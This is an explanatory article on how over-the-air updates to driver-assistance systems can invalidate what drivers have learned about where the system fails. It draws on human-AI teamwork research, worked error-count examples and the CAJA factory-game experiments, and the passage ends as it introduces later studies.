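# When a Car's Software Update Outdates What the Driver Has Learned: Backward Compatibility in Driver-AI Teams

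## What does a driver learn about a driver-assistance system, and what does an update change?

A driver-assistance system is software that steers, brakes or accelerates a car while a human driver supervises it and remains responsible. Manufacturers update this software after selling the car, and an update can change how the car drives. Software engineers call an update backward compatible when older programs that depend on the software still work with the new version. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to users, because an update can also conflict with what a user has learned about where an AI system succeeds and fails. Even a more accurate system can make the team of user and AI perform worse if its errors move to situations the user has stopped checking. A workshop version of the same work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*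 (2019), gives wireless updates to Tesla's Autopilot as an example of the problem.

### What the driver still has to do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full) in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 2, "partial driving automation", matters most here. At this level, the car continuously controls its speed and steering, but only under certain conditions, typically free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads in fair weather (SAE Update, 2022). It relies mainly on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping, which steers between the painted lines.

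PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the SAE levels, says that at every level up to Level 2 the person behind the wheel is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. Systems differ in the details, which owners have to learn for each car. When the driver steers a little within the lane, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on, but General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body.

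Constant supervision seems to require even attention to everything, which people are bad at. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that minds wander during monotonous tasks, and that a driver who has lost track of the road needs time to catch up, which a sudden failure may not allow. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator experiment in which a Level 2 system was allowed to reach its limit in a bend. All 32 drivers crossed into the oncoming lane. Their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to move their hands back to the wheel.

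A driver who waits until the system visibly fails may well react too late. To supervise it usefully, the driver has to expect trouble in particular places, which requires some belief about where the system fails.

Human-factors researchers call that belief a mental model, the driver's working idea of what the system does and when to trust it. After driving the same motorway every day for a few weeks, a commuter might believe that her car holds its lane in dry weather but wanders in the rain. Bansal and colleagues write the simplest form of such a belief as a function *m* that assigns every situation *x* one of two values, trust or do not trust.

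The error boundary, by contrast, is a property of the software. It separates the situations the system handles correctly from those in which it errs. Suppose the commuter's car loses the lane only where the road is wet *and* the paint is worn. Her mental model, that the car fails on any wet road, is cruder than the boundary. She watches needlessly on wet roads with fresh paint, but she is watching whenever the car fails. If she had decided that it fails only after dark, she would miss every failure on a rainy afternoon.

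Reliance is how far a driver lets the system act without checking it closely. On a dry morning the commuter glances at the navigation screen for a few seconds at a time; in rain she keeps both hands on the wheel and her eyes on the lines. Many drivers rely on their systems far more than the rules allow. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) summarises a survey of about 200 users of each of three systems, in which 53% of regular Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The three groups of owners also differ in other ways, so the software may not explain the gaps between them.

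### How drivers learn where the system fails

Some owners do not know which functions their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners and lessees of cars from model year 2021 or later, all models with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard equipment. Of these, 17.1% wrongly said their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% wrongly said it lacked lane keeping. Most were sure of their answers, with 77.5% very or fully confident about lane keeping, the function they more often got wrong. Owners who were both right and confident tended to say they had used the function, while "I never tried it" was typical of those who were wrong and in doubt.

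The Delft researchers checked the answers against a catalogue of standard equipment rather than each car, so a few answers marked wrong may be right. Every car in the sample should also have had both functions, so the study could not detect drivers who wrongly claimed to have one, which is arguably the more dangerous error. The respondents came from an online panel and drove fairly new cars, so the researchers suspect that other owners know less.

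A driver can know that a function exists without knowing where it stops working. Drivers learn these limits from dealers, websites, the owner's manual and, to a large extent, trial and error. Written information has a limited effect. In the simulator experiment with the bend, the car also braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override the braking with the accelerator. Sixteen of the 32 had received the kind of information found in a real manual, so at least nine of those 16 failed.

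Drivers learn about a driver-assistance system quickly at first. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier road study in which 15 newcomers to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their understanding improved steeply on the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, at roughly 115 miles. They seemed less aware of limits they had not encountered on those drives.

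Carney and colleagues then followed ordinary owners for longer, in a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. They recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and analysed the 37 who completed the six months. Each owner took the same test six times. It had 20 true-or-false statements, each with a confidence rating, and three traffic scenes in which the owner had to predict what the car would do. Eight of the 23 questions concerned functions, for example whether the system steers. Fifteen concerned limits, such as whether it reacts to a traffic cone. The average scores, in per cent, ran as follows (the table leaves out week 2):

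| Week | Functions | Limits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5 | 57.5 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 90.2 | 64.5 | 79.4 |
| 8 | 87.5 | 65.6 | 80.2 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 64.3 | 82.5 |
| 24 | 87.8 | 65.9 | 84.1 |

Owners knew the system's functions from the start. They learned mainly about its limits, nearly all of it in the first eight weeks, and after six months they still got about a third of the questions about limits wrong. With so few people, this gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), while the rise in confidence is clearly significant (p < 0.001). The evidence that six months of ownership made people more confident is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them better informed.

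Over the six months, 12 of the 37 drivers became more confident while their scores fell slightly. Their confidence rose 18.5 points to 89.8%, and their share of correct answers fell 3.6 points to 67.0%. The fall in score deserves little weight because Carney and colleagues formed their groups from the final test, so anyone who happened to do badly that day was placed among the low scorers. The test also described a typical system, so an owner may occasionally have lost a point for a belief that was true of her own car. Even allowing for both problems, about a third of the sample was confident and often mistaken.

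Evidence that test scores matter on the road is mixed. Twenty-seven of the owners later drove a simulator in which the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car drifting towards the shoulder. Their scores did not predict how soon they reacted. When Carney and colleagues pooled them with drivers from an earlier experiment, some of whom had received thorough training and some almost none, higher scores were associated with faster reactions in all three scenes. The training itself may explain part of that link.

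Rare failures are especially hard to learn about, since a driver can go for months without meeting one. Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) studied them in a driving simulator in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, a second study for the AAA Foundation. Sixteen people with little or no experience of adaptive cruise control completed four drives, about a week apart, with five scenes in each. In every drive, all participants met three routine problem cases, such as fog, cyclists in the lane or traffic cones at its edge. For half of the participants, the other two scenes were harmless, such as a row of billboards. The other half instead met two rare cases, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes, a cement truck with an unusual outline or an oncoming car in the driver's own lane.

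After each drive, the participants rated 54 statements about the system. Their scores multiplied correctness by confidence, and a confident mistake lost twice as many points as a confident right answer earned. Drivers who had encountered the rare failures averaged 8.1 points, compared with 5.8 for the others, who needed all four sessions to reach the level the first group had shown after one. But the first group also trusted the system less (3.6 against 4.7 on the trust scale) and found the driving more mentally demanding (3.5 against 1.9).

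It is unclear how much of the difference rarity itself explains. As Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge, the better-informed drivers met 20 problem cases in all and the others only 12, so they may have learned more merely because they met more problems. The drivers were also not tested before the first drive, and with only eight people in each group, one group may by chance have known more from the start. Greater knowledge also did not reliably lead to action, since the drivers who scored higher switched the system off in 15.6% of the routine problem cases, against 25.8% for the rest. Still, both AAA studies and the road study with the 15 newcomers fit the view that people learn the limits they run into.

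### What an update changes

What the driver has learned applies to one version of the software, and an over-the-air update replaces that version wirelessly, without a visit to a workshop. According to the *Software Updates* chapter of the Tesla Model S owner's manual, the car downloads the new version, usually over the owner's Wi-Fi. If the owner has switched on automatic installation, the car can install the update at 2 a.m. while parked at home. Release notes then appear on the touchscreen, and Tesla strongly recommends reading them because they may contain important safety information. Tesla decides when each car gets a release, and the owner cannot go back to an earlier one. A system's functionality can therefore change from one drive to the next, as the National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025) observes.

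What the commuter has to relearn depends on what the release contains. In the simplest case, it adds a function. Her car could only hold its lane before, and now it can also change lanes by itself. She gets a new setting and probably a line in the release notes. She may ignore the new function, as many owners in the Delft survey seem to have ignored functions their cars came with. Either way, what she already knows about lane keeping remains true.

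An update can also extend a system to new kinds of road. A system that previously worked only on motorways becomes available on country roads, and the driver finds out when the option to start it appears there. She has no experience of how it handles farm tracks and blind bends, and she may fill this gap in her mental model with what she learned on the motorway.

Some releases change the driver monitoring, which is how the car checks that the driver is paying attention and how soon it warns her if she is not. Drivers notice this quickly because the warnings come more or less often than before. The error boundary stays the same, but drivers' reliance on the system may change, because fewer warnings make it easier to look away for longer.

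An update may also replace the statistical model that does much of the work of interpreting camera images with one trained on more or different data. Ordinary training rewards the new model for being right on its training examples and takes no account of which cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues explain that retraining can therefore introduce new errors even as the total number of errors falls. The commuter's car might now follow worn paint in the rain but lose its lane on dry mornings, when low sun lights up a strip of tar beside the line. Her mental model would then be false, rather than incomplete, in the same conditions in which she has learned to look at the navigation screen.

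This is the hardest of these changes to notice. The buttons, icons and menu name stay the same, and most of the drive feels the same or smoother. Names are a poor guide to what a system can do. Nissan, for example, has used ProPILOT Assist both for a version that requires hands on the wheel and for one that permits hands-free driving. Release notes would help if they listed the situations in which the new model does worse, but the manufacturer would first have to know them, and the owner would have to read the list. Otherwise, drivers have to discover the new failures one at a time through experience, and the owners in the six-month study still didn't know a third of the limits of systems they had been using since they bought the car. Neither AAA study changed the software partway through, so they don't show how long a driver with settled habits takes to notice that the limits have moved.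 Such a driver may well take longer than a beginner, because a beginner expects surprises.

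## Why can a more accurate system lead to worse decisions by driver and car together?

A more accurate update does harm when the share of errors the driver corrects falls so far that more errors go uncorrected than before. Bansal and colleagues developed this argument for software that gives advice, and it needs some changes to apply to a car.

### From a doctor's decisions to a driver's

Bansal and colleagues describe AI-advised decisions as a cycle of four steps. A case comes up. The AI system recommends an action, which may be wrong. The person considers the recommendation and decides what to do. She then receives a reward or penalty that depends on what she did, what would have been best and how much time she spent. From these results, she gradually learns when to accept the recommendation and when to overrule it.

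Their example is a doctor whose AI system predicts whether discharged patients will be readmitted to hospital. The predictions are right 95% of the time, and she uses them to choose patients for a costly support programme that could prevent some readmissions. After a year, she has learned that she can trust the system on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about these errors, so she may make the wrong choice for some of these patients.

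Whether her decisions get worse depends on which patients the errors concern, as well as on the two percentages. Per 1,000 patients, the system's errors fall from 50 to 20. Suppose that all 50 old errors concerned younger patients, whose predictions she checks, and that she corrected 45 of them, leaving five wrong decisions. If all 20 new errors concern elderly patients and she accepts every one, she makes 20 wrong decisions. If only two concern elderly patients and she still corrects nine in ten of the rest, she makes about four. Developers seldom make this calculation. According to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a plain-language account of the same research, they judge updates by the model's performance alone, often its accuracy on standard test data.

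In the third step of the cycle, a doctor decides before anything happens to the patient, but a driver-assistance system steers or brakes first, and the driver then lets it continue or takes over. If she does nothing, she has accepted its action, even if she was looking at the navigation screen and didn't know there was a decision to make.

The driver also has very little time to react. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* cites an experiment in which a car with adaptive cruise control and lane centring did not react to a braking vehicle ahead. Drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than when driving manually, and at 120 km/h a car covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. Drivers who knew the system's limits and had experience with it could brake about as quickly as in manual driving.

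A driver also learns less from the result at the end of the cycle. If the car drifts towards the line on an empty road and then recovers, a driver who was looking elsewhere will not learn that it made an error.

### Counting the errors that get past the driver

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the driver corrects in time. It can differ from one kind of situation to another. If the system makes *eᵢ* errors in situations of kind *i*, and the driver's catch rate there is *cᵢ*, the number of uncaught errors is

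*U* = Σ *eᵢ* × (1 − *cᵢ*)

where Σ means adding up over all kinds of situation. An update changes the number of errors in each kind by Δ*eᵢ*. As long as the driver behaves as before, uncaught errors change by

Δ*U* = Σ Δ*eᵢ* × (1 − *cᵢ*)

The update does harm when this sum is positive. That can happen even when the car makes fewer errors in total, because errors the driver is likely to miss add more to the sum.

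The argument depends on drivers catching the system's errors at different rates in different situations, and some evidence suggests that drivers watch more closely when they see a reason to. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a simulator study of 40 drivers using a Level 3 system, which lets the driver watch videos but requires her to take back control when necessary. In one drive, the weather was sunny and the system worked well. In another, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly four times, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on their performance. They took over an average of 3.32 times in the risky drive and 1.32 times in the calm one, and the share of time they spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%. Because the rain, swerves and pay all changed together, the study cannot show which of them made the drivers more careful.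 *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) cites earlier findings that Level 2 drivers may also look away from the road more when the system is on.

A driver who is watching the road can still fail to catch the system's mistakes. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers and a highly reliable but imperfect system. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into a stationary car or a garbage bag that they were looking at, and neither reminders to supervise nor instruction about the system's limits prevented this. The researchers conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but, because of mistaken expectations, did not understand that they had to act. How often a driver catches the system's mistakes therefore depends partly on what she believes the car will do, and an update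 can make that belief false without changing where she looks.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Over several months, the commuter meets 10,000 situations in which her car could make an error. Of these, 6,000 are on dry roads, where she trusts the car and catches 30% of its errors. The other 4,000 are on wet roads, where she distrusts it and catches 95%.

The old software makes 10 errors on dry roads and 390 on wet ones. The driver misses 7 of the dry-road errors and 19.5 of the wet-road errors, or 26.5 in all. An update then raises the dry-road errors to 60 and cuts the wet-road errors to 140. The car now makes half as many errors, but at the same rates the driver misses 42 on dry roads and 7 on wet roads, a total of 49.

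| Software and driver | Errors on dry roads | Errors on wet roads | All errors | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 390 | 400 | 26.5 |
| New version, habits unchanged | 60 | 140 | 200 | 49 |
| Compatible version, habits unchanged | 10 | 190 | 200 | 16.5 |
| New version, after relearning | 60 | 140 | 200 | 10 |

With the old software she caught about 93% of all errors, because nearly all of them happened where she was watching. With the new software she catches about 75%, although she is watching exactly as before.

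The driver misses 70% of the car's errors on dry roads and 5% on wet roads, so one extra dry-road error cancels the benefit of removing 14 wet-road errors. The update adds 50 dry-road errors, so it would have to remove 700 wet-road errors to compensate, and the old version made only 390. Even if the updated car never failed on wet roads, she would miss 42 errors, more than she missed before the update.

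A compatible update makes no errors in cases the old version handled correctly. The one in the table also makes 200 errors, but all in cases the old version got wrong too, so they occur where the commuter expects them. She fails to catch 16.5 of them, compared with 49 for the other update, which is equally accurate. Because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two updates, Bansal and colleagues add a compatibility score.

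The last row shows the result if she relearns and catches 95% of errors everywhere. She is better off than she was with the old version, but part of the gain comes from watching dry roads more closely. The same effort would have reduced the old version's uncaught errors from 26.5 to 20.

The result doesn't depend on the guess of exactly 30%; it holds as long as she catches fewer than 75% of the errors the update adds on dry roads. On wet roads, the update removes 250 errors, 12.5 of which she would have missed. On dry roads it adds 50 errors, and the two effects balance if she misses a quarter of those. A driver who catches more than 75% of them benefits from the update at once, without relearning anything.

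The formula also gives every uncaught error the same weight. A slight drift on an empty road matters less than a drift towards a lorry, and a fuller calculation would weight each error by the harm it typically does. In the example, the update would be an improvement if an uncaught error on a wet road did more than 2.8 times as much harm as one on a dry road.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, make a more general argument that includes the cost of the person's effort. In their model she either accepts a recommendation or solves the task herself. A correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake costs β points, and solving the task costs her λ points of effort. If she solves it correctly with probability *a*, she should accept the recommendation only when its chance of being right is at least

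*a* − λ / (1 + β)

For a person who never errs (*a* = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, this threshold is 75%. If a mistake loses her nine points instead of one, the threshold rises to 95%. She ignores recommendations below the threshold, so making them somewhat more accurate doesn't help her, but she accepts those above it, including any that are wrong. A developer who wants the best results from person and system together may therefore accept more errors in cases that the person handles anyway.

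The experiments support this only in part. On data constructed to illustrate the problem, a simple model trained for the joint payoff raised the average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654, although it was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard model. On all four real datasets (on loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital), training for the joint payoff slightly lowered the payoff counted from right and wrong decisions. The person in these experiments was a formula that never made a mistake of its own. The results show that the most accurate model *can* lead to a lower joint payoff, but not that it often does.

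### Why relearning is slow

The commuter can cut her uncaught errors from 49 to 10 only if she discovers that dry roads have become less safe. The system makes 60 errors in 6,000 dry-road situations, so she meets the first after about 100 situations on average. If errors occur independently, there is a 37% chance that her first 100 dry-road situations pass without one, and a 13% chance that the first 200 do. She may also fail to notice an error. If she notices only the 30% that she catches, she waits about 333 dry-road situations on average before noticing one. A jolt or another driver's horn would alert her to some of the rest.

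One failure would not prove much either, since the old version also failed on dry roads about once in every 600 situations. A common formula for rational learning shows how far a single failure should change her mind. If *p* is the reliability she expected beforehand, and *S* is the number of past cases that this expectation is worth, her new estimate is

(*S* × *p* + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures)

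Suppose the driver's trust rests on 600 dry-road situations with one failure, and the first 100 after the update bring another failure. Her estimate of the failure rate should rise from 0.17% to 0.29%, but the true rate is now 1%. After 600 situations and six failures with the new software, her estimate would still be only 0.58%. Her reasoning is sound, but she treats the car as the same system throughout, so the old version's long good record keeps her estimate low. If she knew that the update had changed how the car finds its lane, she could give that record less weight and learn faster.

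People tend to learn more slowly than they would by following the formula. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI system for ten rounds each of grammar, travel-planning and image tasks. After every round they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 rounds, the rating did not change. On average, people revised their ratings by about half the amount the formula gives.

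Biswas and colleagues stress that some of these unchanged ratings may hide small changes of mind or result from rounding or boredom. But participants who never changed their rating in 30 rounds ended as far from the AI's true accuracy as they began, while the others got closer. People also changed their ratings more often when the outcome was further from what they expected, which gives some reason for hope. A failure on a road where the commuter fully trusts the car would be such a surprise. But unlike the participants, who always learned whether the AI had erred, drivers often do not find out.

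Even a failure she notices may make her more careful only for a while. In a third drive, Ebinger and colleagues had the car swerve strongly towards the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Drivers who met these failures early in the drive watched the road more for a time, but by the end they were watching it about as much as at the start. Relaxing made sense, since the swerves had stopped. But the commuter's experience would look much the same to her, with one failure and then perhaps a hundred uneventful situations.

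Errors may also be harder to catch when they are rare. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) analysed experiments in which people watched road videos lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a hazard that required immediate action. People missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when 4% of the videos contained a hazard as when 50% did. The effect was weaker when participants received no feedback on their answers. Judging short clips is also a different task from supervising a car.

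If something similar happens in driving, the commuter's catch rate on wet roads will not stay at 95% once errors there become less frequent. That would weaken the case for compatible updates too, because the compatible version in the table loses its whole benefit if her catch rate on wet roads falls just below 90%. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* calls the general problem an irony of automation: as the system improves, drivers pay less attention and become less able to take over.

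The damage from an incompatible update also depends on how long the driver keeps her old habits. While she keeps them, she has 22.5 more uncaught errors per 10,000 situations than before the update. Once she has relearned, she has 16.5 fewer than before the update. If she changed her habits all at once, making up for the extra errors would take about 1.4 times as long as she had kept the old habits. Another update that moves the errors again before then could keep her from ever making up for them.

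### Distrusting a system that has improved

The commuter can also make the opposite mistake and keep overriding the car where it has improved. On wet roads, its error rate has fallen from 9.75% to 3.5%. If she takes over in a fifth of the wet-road situations that the car is handling correctly, these needless takeovers rise from 722 to 772 after the update, because the car now handles more situations correctly. The count of uncaught errors omits the effort of these takeovers and the occasional mistake she makes while steering herself.

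Such distrust is common. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that people tend to disregard automated aids that are not perfectly accurate, even when the advice might help. *Do you trust me?*, a study of how drivers respond to automated evasive manoeuvres, cites research linking lower trust to more driver takeovers, and higher trust to slower takeovers or none. Ebinger and colleagues point out that drivers who are reluctant to use a system after a temporary failure lose its benefits, including any safety benefits, until their trust recovers.

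Unneeded distrust is also hard to unlearn. If the commuter takes over too early, she never sees what the car would have done, so she can keep distrusting it however much it improves. If she trusts the car too much, its failures will eventually give her some evidence that she is wrong.

In the example, though, she is much better off keeping her caution on wet roads than losing it. Wet roads are still more dangerous, with an error rate of 3.5% against 1% on dry roads. If she noticed only that the car was driving better in the rain, and relaxed there until she caught just 30% of its errors, she would miss 140 errors, 98 on wet roads and 42 on dry ones. That is nearly three times as many as she misses with her outdated habits.

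### When the effect disappears

A more accurate update does no harm of this kind if the driver can check every action easily and in time. If she catches 95% of errors everywhere, the update in the example reduces uncaught errors from 20 to 10. A system that suggests a lane change and waits for her approval gives her nearly as much control as the doctor has. Automated parking at walking pace may do the same, because she can stop the car before it touches anything. She rarely has that much time when the car is steering at motorway speed.

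The effect also disappears if she watches equally closely everywhere. With the same catch rate *c* in every situation, uncaught errors are (1 − *c*) times all errors, so halving the errors halves the uncaught ones. Even for a careless driver who catches only 30% of errors everywhere, the update reduces uncaught errors from 280 to 140.

The commuter would still do worse by watching every situation equally. Her catch rate averages 56% over all 10,000 situations. If she spread the same vigilance evenly and caught 56% of errors everywhere, she would miss 176 errors with the old version and 88 with the new one. With her mental model, she misses 26.5 with the old version and, although the model is then out of date, 49 with the new one. The update therefore destroys much of the value of what she has learned, but in this example not all of it.

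Finally, an update can invalidate a mental model only if the driver has formed one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows experimentally that people's mental models depend on how simple and consistent the system's error boundary is, and that simple, consistent boundaries are easier to learn. A boundary is simple if it can be described briefly ("fails on wet roads with worn paint" is simpler than a rule with six conditions), and consistent if the system fails every time those conditions occur.

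If a car's errors look random to its driver, when she watches closely has little to do with when the car fails. Averaged over many such drivers, an update that halves the errors should then roughly halve the uncaught ones. For one driver with mistaken beliefs about when her car fails, the result depends on chance. If she watches closely only after dark but the car fails mainly in daytime rain, she would even benefit from an update that shifted its errors to nighttime.

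## Has the effect been shown in experiments with people?

Yes, although the most direct evidence comes from a web game. Bansal and colleagues let players learn when an AI assistant failed, then replaced it partway through with a more accurate version that failed in different situations, and the players' earnings fell. The size of the drop depends heavily on the game's rules. Later experiments in which an AI system changed versions mostly tested related questions, such as whether people notice the change or can tell if it was an improvement.

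### The factory game

The game runs on CAJA, an open-source platform that Bansal and colleagues built for such studies. The player works on an assembly line and decides whether each object is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always produces the right answer. Pressing the button represents doing the task herself, and she gives up the money she could have earned by accepting a correct recommendation.

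| | Accept | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin is right | +4 cents | 0 |
| Marvin is wrong | −16 cents | 0 |

At first Marvin is right 80% of the time. Over 100 rounds, a player who always accepts gains 4 cents in each of 80 rounds and loses 16 cents in each of the other 20. Her gains and losses both total $3.20, so on average she earns nothing. A player who always computes also earns nothing. A player who knows exactly when Marvin fails accepts 80 times, computes 20 times and earns $3.20. A player's expected earnings therefore depend on her mental model of Marvin.

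The platform assigns the correct answers at random, so nobody can become good at spotting defects. Bansal and colleagues designed it this way because they feared that a study in a real workplace would largely measure each expert's experience. Players can learn Marvin's error boundary, however. They see an object's shape, colour and size but not its contents, and Marvin's errors follow a rule about the visible features, such as failing on blue squares. After every round, players see what they have earned. Different players get different rules of the same form, because some colours or shapes may be easier to notice than others.

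### How players learn where Marvin fails

For *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people to play each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Over the rounds, the players' average earnings moved closer to what an imaginary player who knew the rule from the start would earn.

This learning can be roundabout, as one player's record shows. Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. The player accepted a wrong answer on a small red circle, lost 16 cents and began to compute small red circles. She then lost money repeatedly on small blue circles before computing those too. Later she accepted a small red circle again and lost again. She began to treat all small circles alike only after that. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

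Her early belief was too narrow, which was the more expensive kind of mistake in this game. A broader belief, that Marvin failed on all small objects, would have led her to compute some objects needlessly at 4 cents each, but each error she missed cost her 16 cents.

Players scored lower when the rule had two separate parts (say, red squares and also small circles) than when it had one. Scores also generally fell as more features became visible, because there were more possible rules to consider.

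Bansal and colleagues also made Marvin's errors less predictable. In some versions it failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and on no others. This made learning harder, but the share of players who chose correctly still rose during the game. In another version it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of those that didn't. In that version, the share stayed close to half.

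The payoffs may explain part of this. When Marvin is right about 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting them earns 1 cent each on average instead of 4. The player then has less to gain from knowing the rule, and the occasional losses on these objects make the rule harder to find. Drivers are in a similar position, because a car can also fail occasionally on roads where it usually works.

### The update at round 75

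In their main experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people play 150 rounds of the game. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. They divided the players into three groups.

In one group, the error boundary stayed the same, so Marvin became more accurate but still made errors on the same kind of object. Another group got a compatible update, which narrowed the rule for its errors, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so players could still safely accept everything they could before. In the group with the incompatible update, the new rule also combined three features, but it covered objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly.

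The compatible update raised players' earnings. With the incompatible update, they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their earnings levelled off before round 75, then dropped, then levelled off again as they learned the new boundary.

Suppose a player has mastered the old rule and never relearns, so she computes blue squares, a fifth of all objects, and accepts everything else. If all the new errors fall on other objects, then in every 100 rounds she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents, down from $3.20. She would do better to forget the rule and accept everything, which now earns $1.00. In the invented driving example, by contrast, the commuter's outdated mental model was still better than none.

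After a compatible update, a player who keeps the same habits still earns $3.20 per 100 rounds. To earn the new maximum of $3.40, she would have to discover that large blue squares have become safe. Players who never learned the old rule also benefit, because Marvin makes fewer errors for them to miss.

### How much depends on the design

The payoffs make it hard for an incompatible update to help. In the 75 rounds after the update, a perfect player could earn $2.55 with the new Marvin and $2.40 with the old one. The update was therefore worth at most 15 cents to a player who had mastered the old Marvin, and missing a single error cost 16 cents. She would earn less than with the old one unless she worked out the new rule without missing any new errors. In a longer game she could come out ahead, but she would need 80 rounds of perfect play with the new Marvin to make up for each error she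 had missed.

The fall in earnings is therefore not very surprising. How people reacted is more informative. They did not adapt at once, even though they saw their losses immediately and had money at stake, but their performance settled again before the game ended.

The comparison with the old Marvin is also hard to judge, because none of the three groups played all 150 rounds without an update. Bansal and colleagues plot a separate line for workers whose Marvin was not updated, but they don't explain in the workshop paper where it comes from. If other players produced it, the gap may partly reflect differences between the two sets of people. The paper's main claim, that a more accurate system can be worse than the one it replaces, depends on this comparison. The contrast between the compatible and incompatible groups is more reliable, because both played with the same kind of Marvin until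 round 75 and then got a version that was 85% accurate. The drop in the incompatible group's own earnings at round 75 doesn't depend on the no-update line either.

In the workshop paper, Bansal and colleagues do not state how many people took part in the update study, and they report no statistical test of the differences. For *Beyond Accuracy* they dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who were not trying, which leaves about 19 of the 25 in each version. If the update study was about that size, a few unusual players could have shifted its curves noticeably. The same filter would have removed players who were trying but never understood Marvin. Those players had no accurate mental model for an update to make outdated, so excluding them would make an incompatible update look more harmful than it is for people in general.

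It is less clear whether the new rules were harder to learn because they combined three features instead of two. Bansal and colleagues say in the workshop paper that rules with fewer features are easier to learn. But in *Beyond Accuracy* they found that, for a given number of visible features, players scored higher when a one-part rule combined more of them, because the errors became more specific. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between the compatible and incompatible groups, since both had rules with three features.

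### What would differ in a car

Several features of the game make relearning easier than it would be on the road. Players can think about each object for as long as they like, while a driver may have a second or two. Errors are also frequent, with about 11 in the 75 rounds after the update, and a player who accepts one sees a loss of 16 cents. In the invented driving example, the updated car fails in 1% of dry-road situations, so the commuter would need about 1,100 of them to encounter 11 errors, and she would not notice every error.

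The feedback probably matters a great deal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments in which people talked to AI assistants that differed in how helpful they were. When participants received feedback after each conversation, they came to rely on the assistants to different degrees over the first trials. In the other experiment, 144 psychology students received no feedback, and their reliance did not change systematically with experience. Their ratings of the assistants did differ somewhat, so they seem to have noticed a difference without acting on it. The assistants were not updated during either experiment, and the comparison between feedback and no feedback is across separate experiments. Still, the results give some reason to think that CAJA's players adapted as fast as they did because they saw the result of every round.

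Players had also held their mental models for only 75 rounds, while a driver's habits may be months old. A driver has many more features to consider than the colour, shape and size used in the game, such as the height of the sun or a strip of tar beside the lane line.

Other differences would make the loss smaller in a car. A player cannot take back a wrong recommendation once she accepts it, but a driver who trusts her car still catches some of its errors, because she can see the road and knows how to drive. Players had no such skill, and Microsoft's 2019 account of the research described CAJA as in an early phase, with support for users of varying expertise still to come. Drivers' mental models are also cruder than the rule "Marvin fails on blue squares", so drivers have less knowledge that an update could make wrong.

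Bansal and colleagues also chose the new error boundary to conflict with the old one. A real update may move only a few errors into situations where drivers trust the car, and the experiment cannot show how often updates move more. The game may well overstate how much drivers' performance drops at first, though it probably understates how long they need to adapt.

### Later experiments with changing AI systems

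*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, notes that little earlier work has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the performance of human-AI teams. Three experiments since CAJA have changed the AI system partway through or given people two versions of it, but none repeated CAJA's design.

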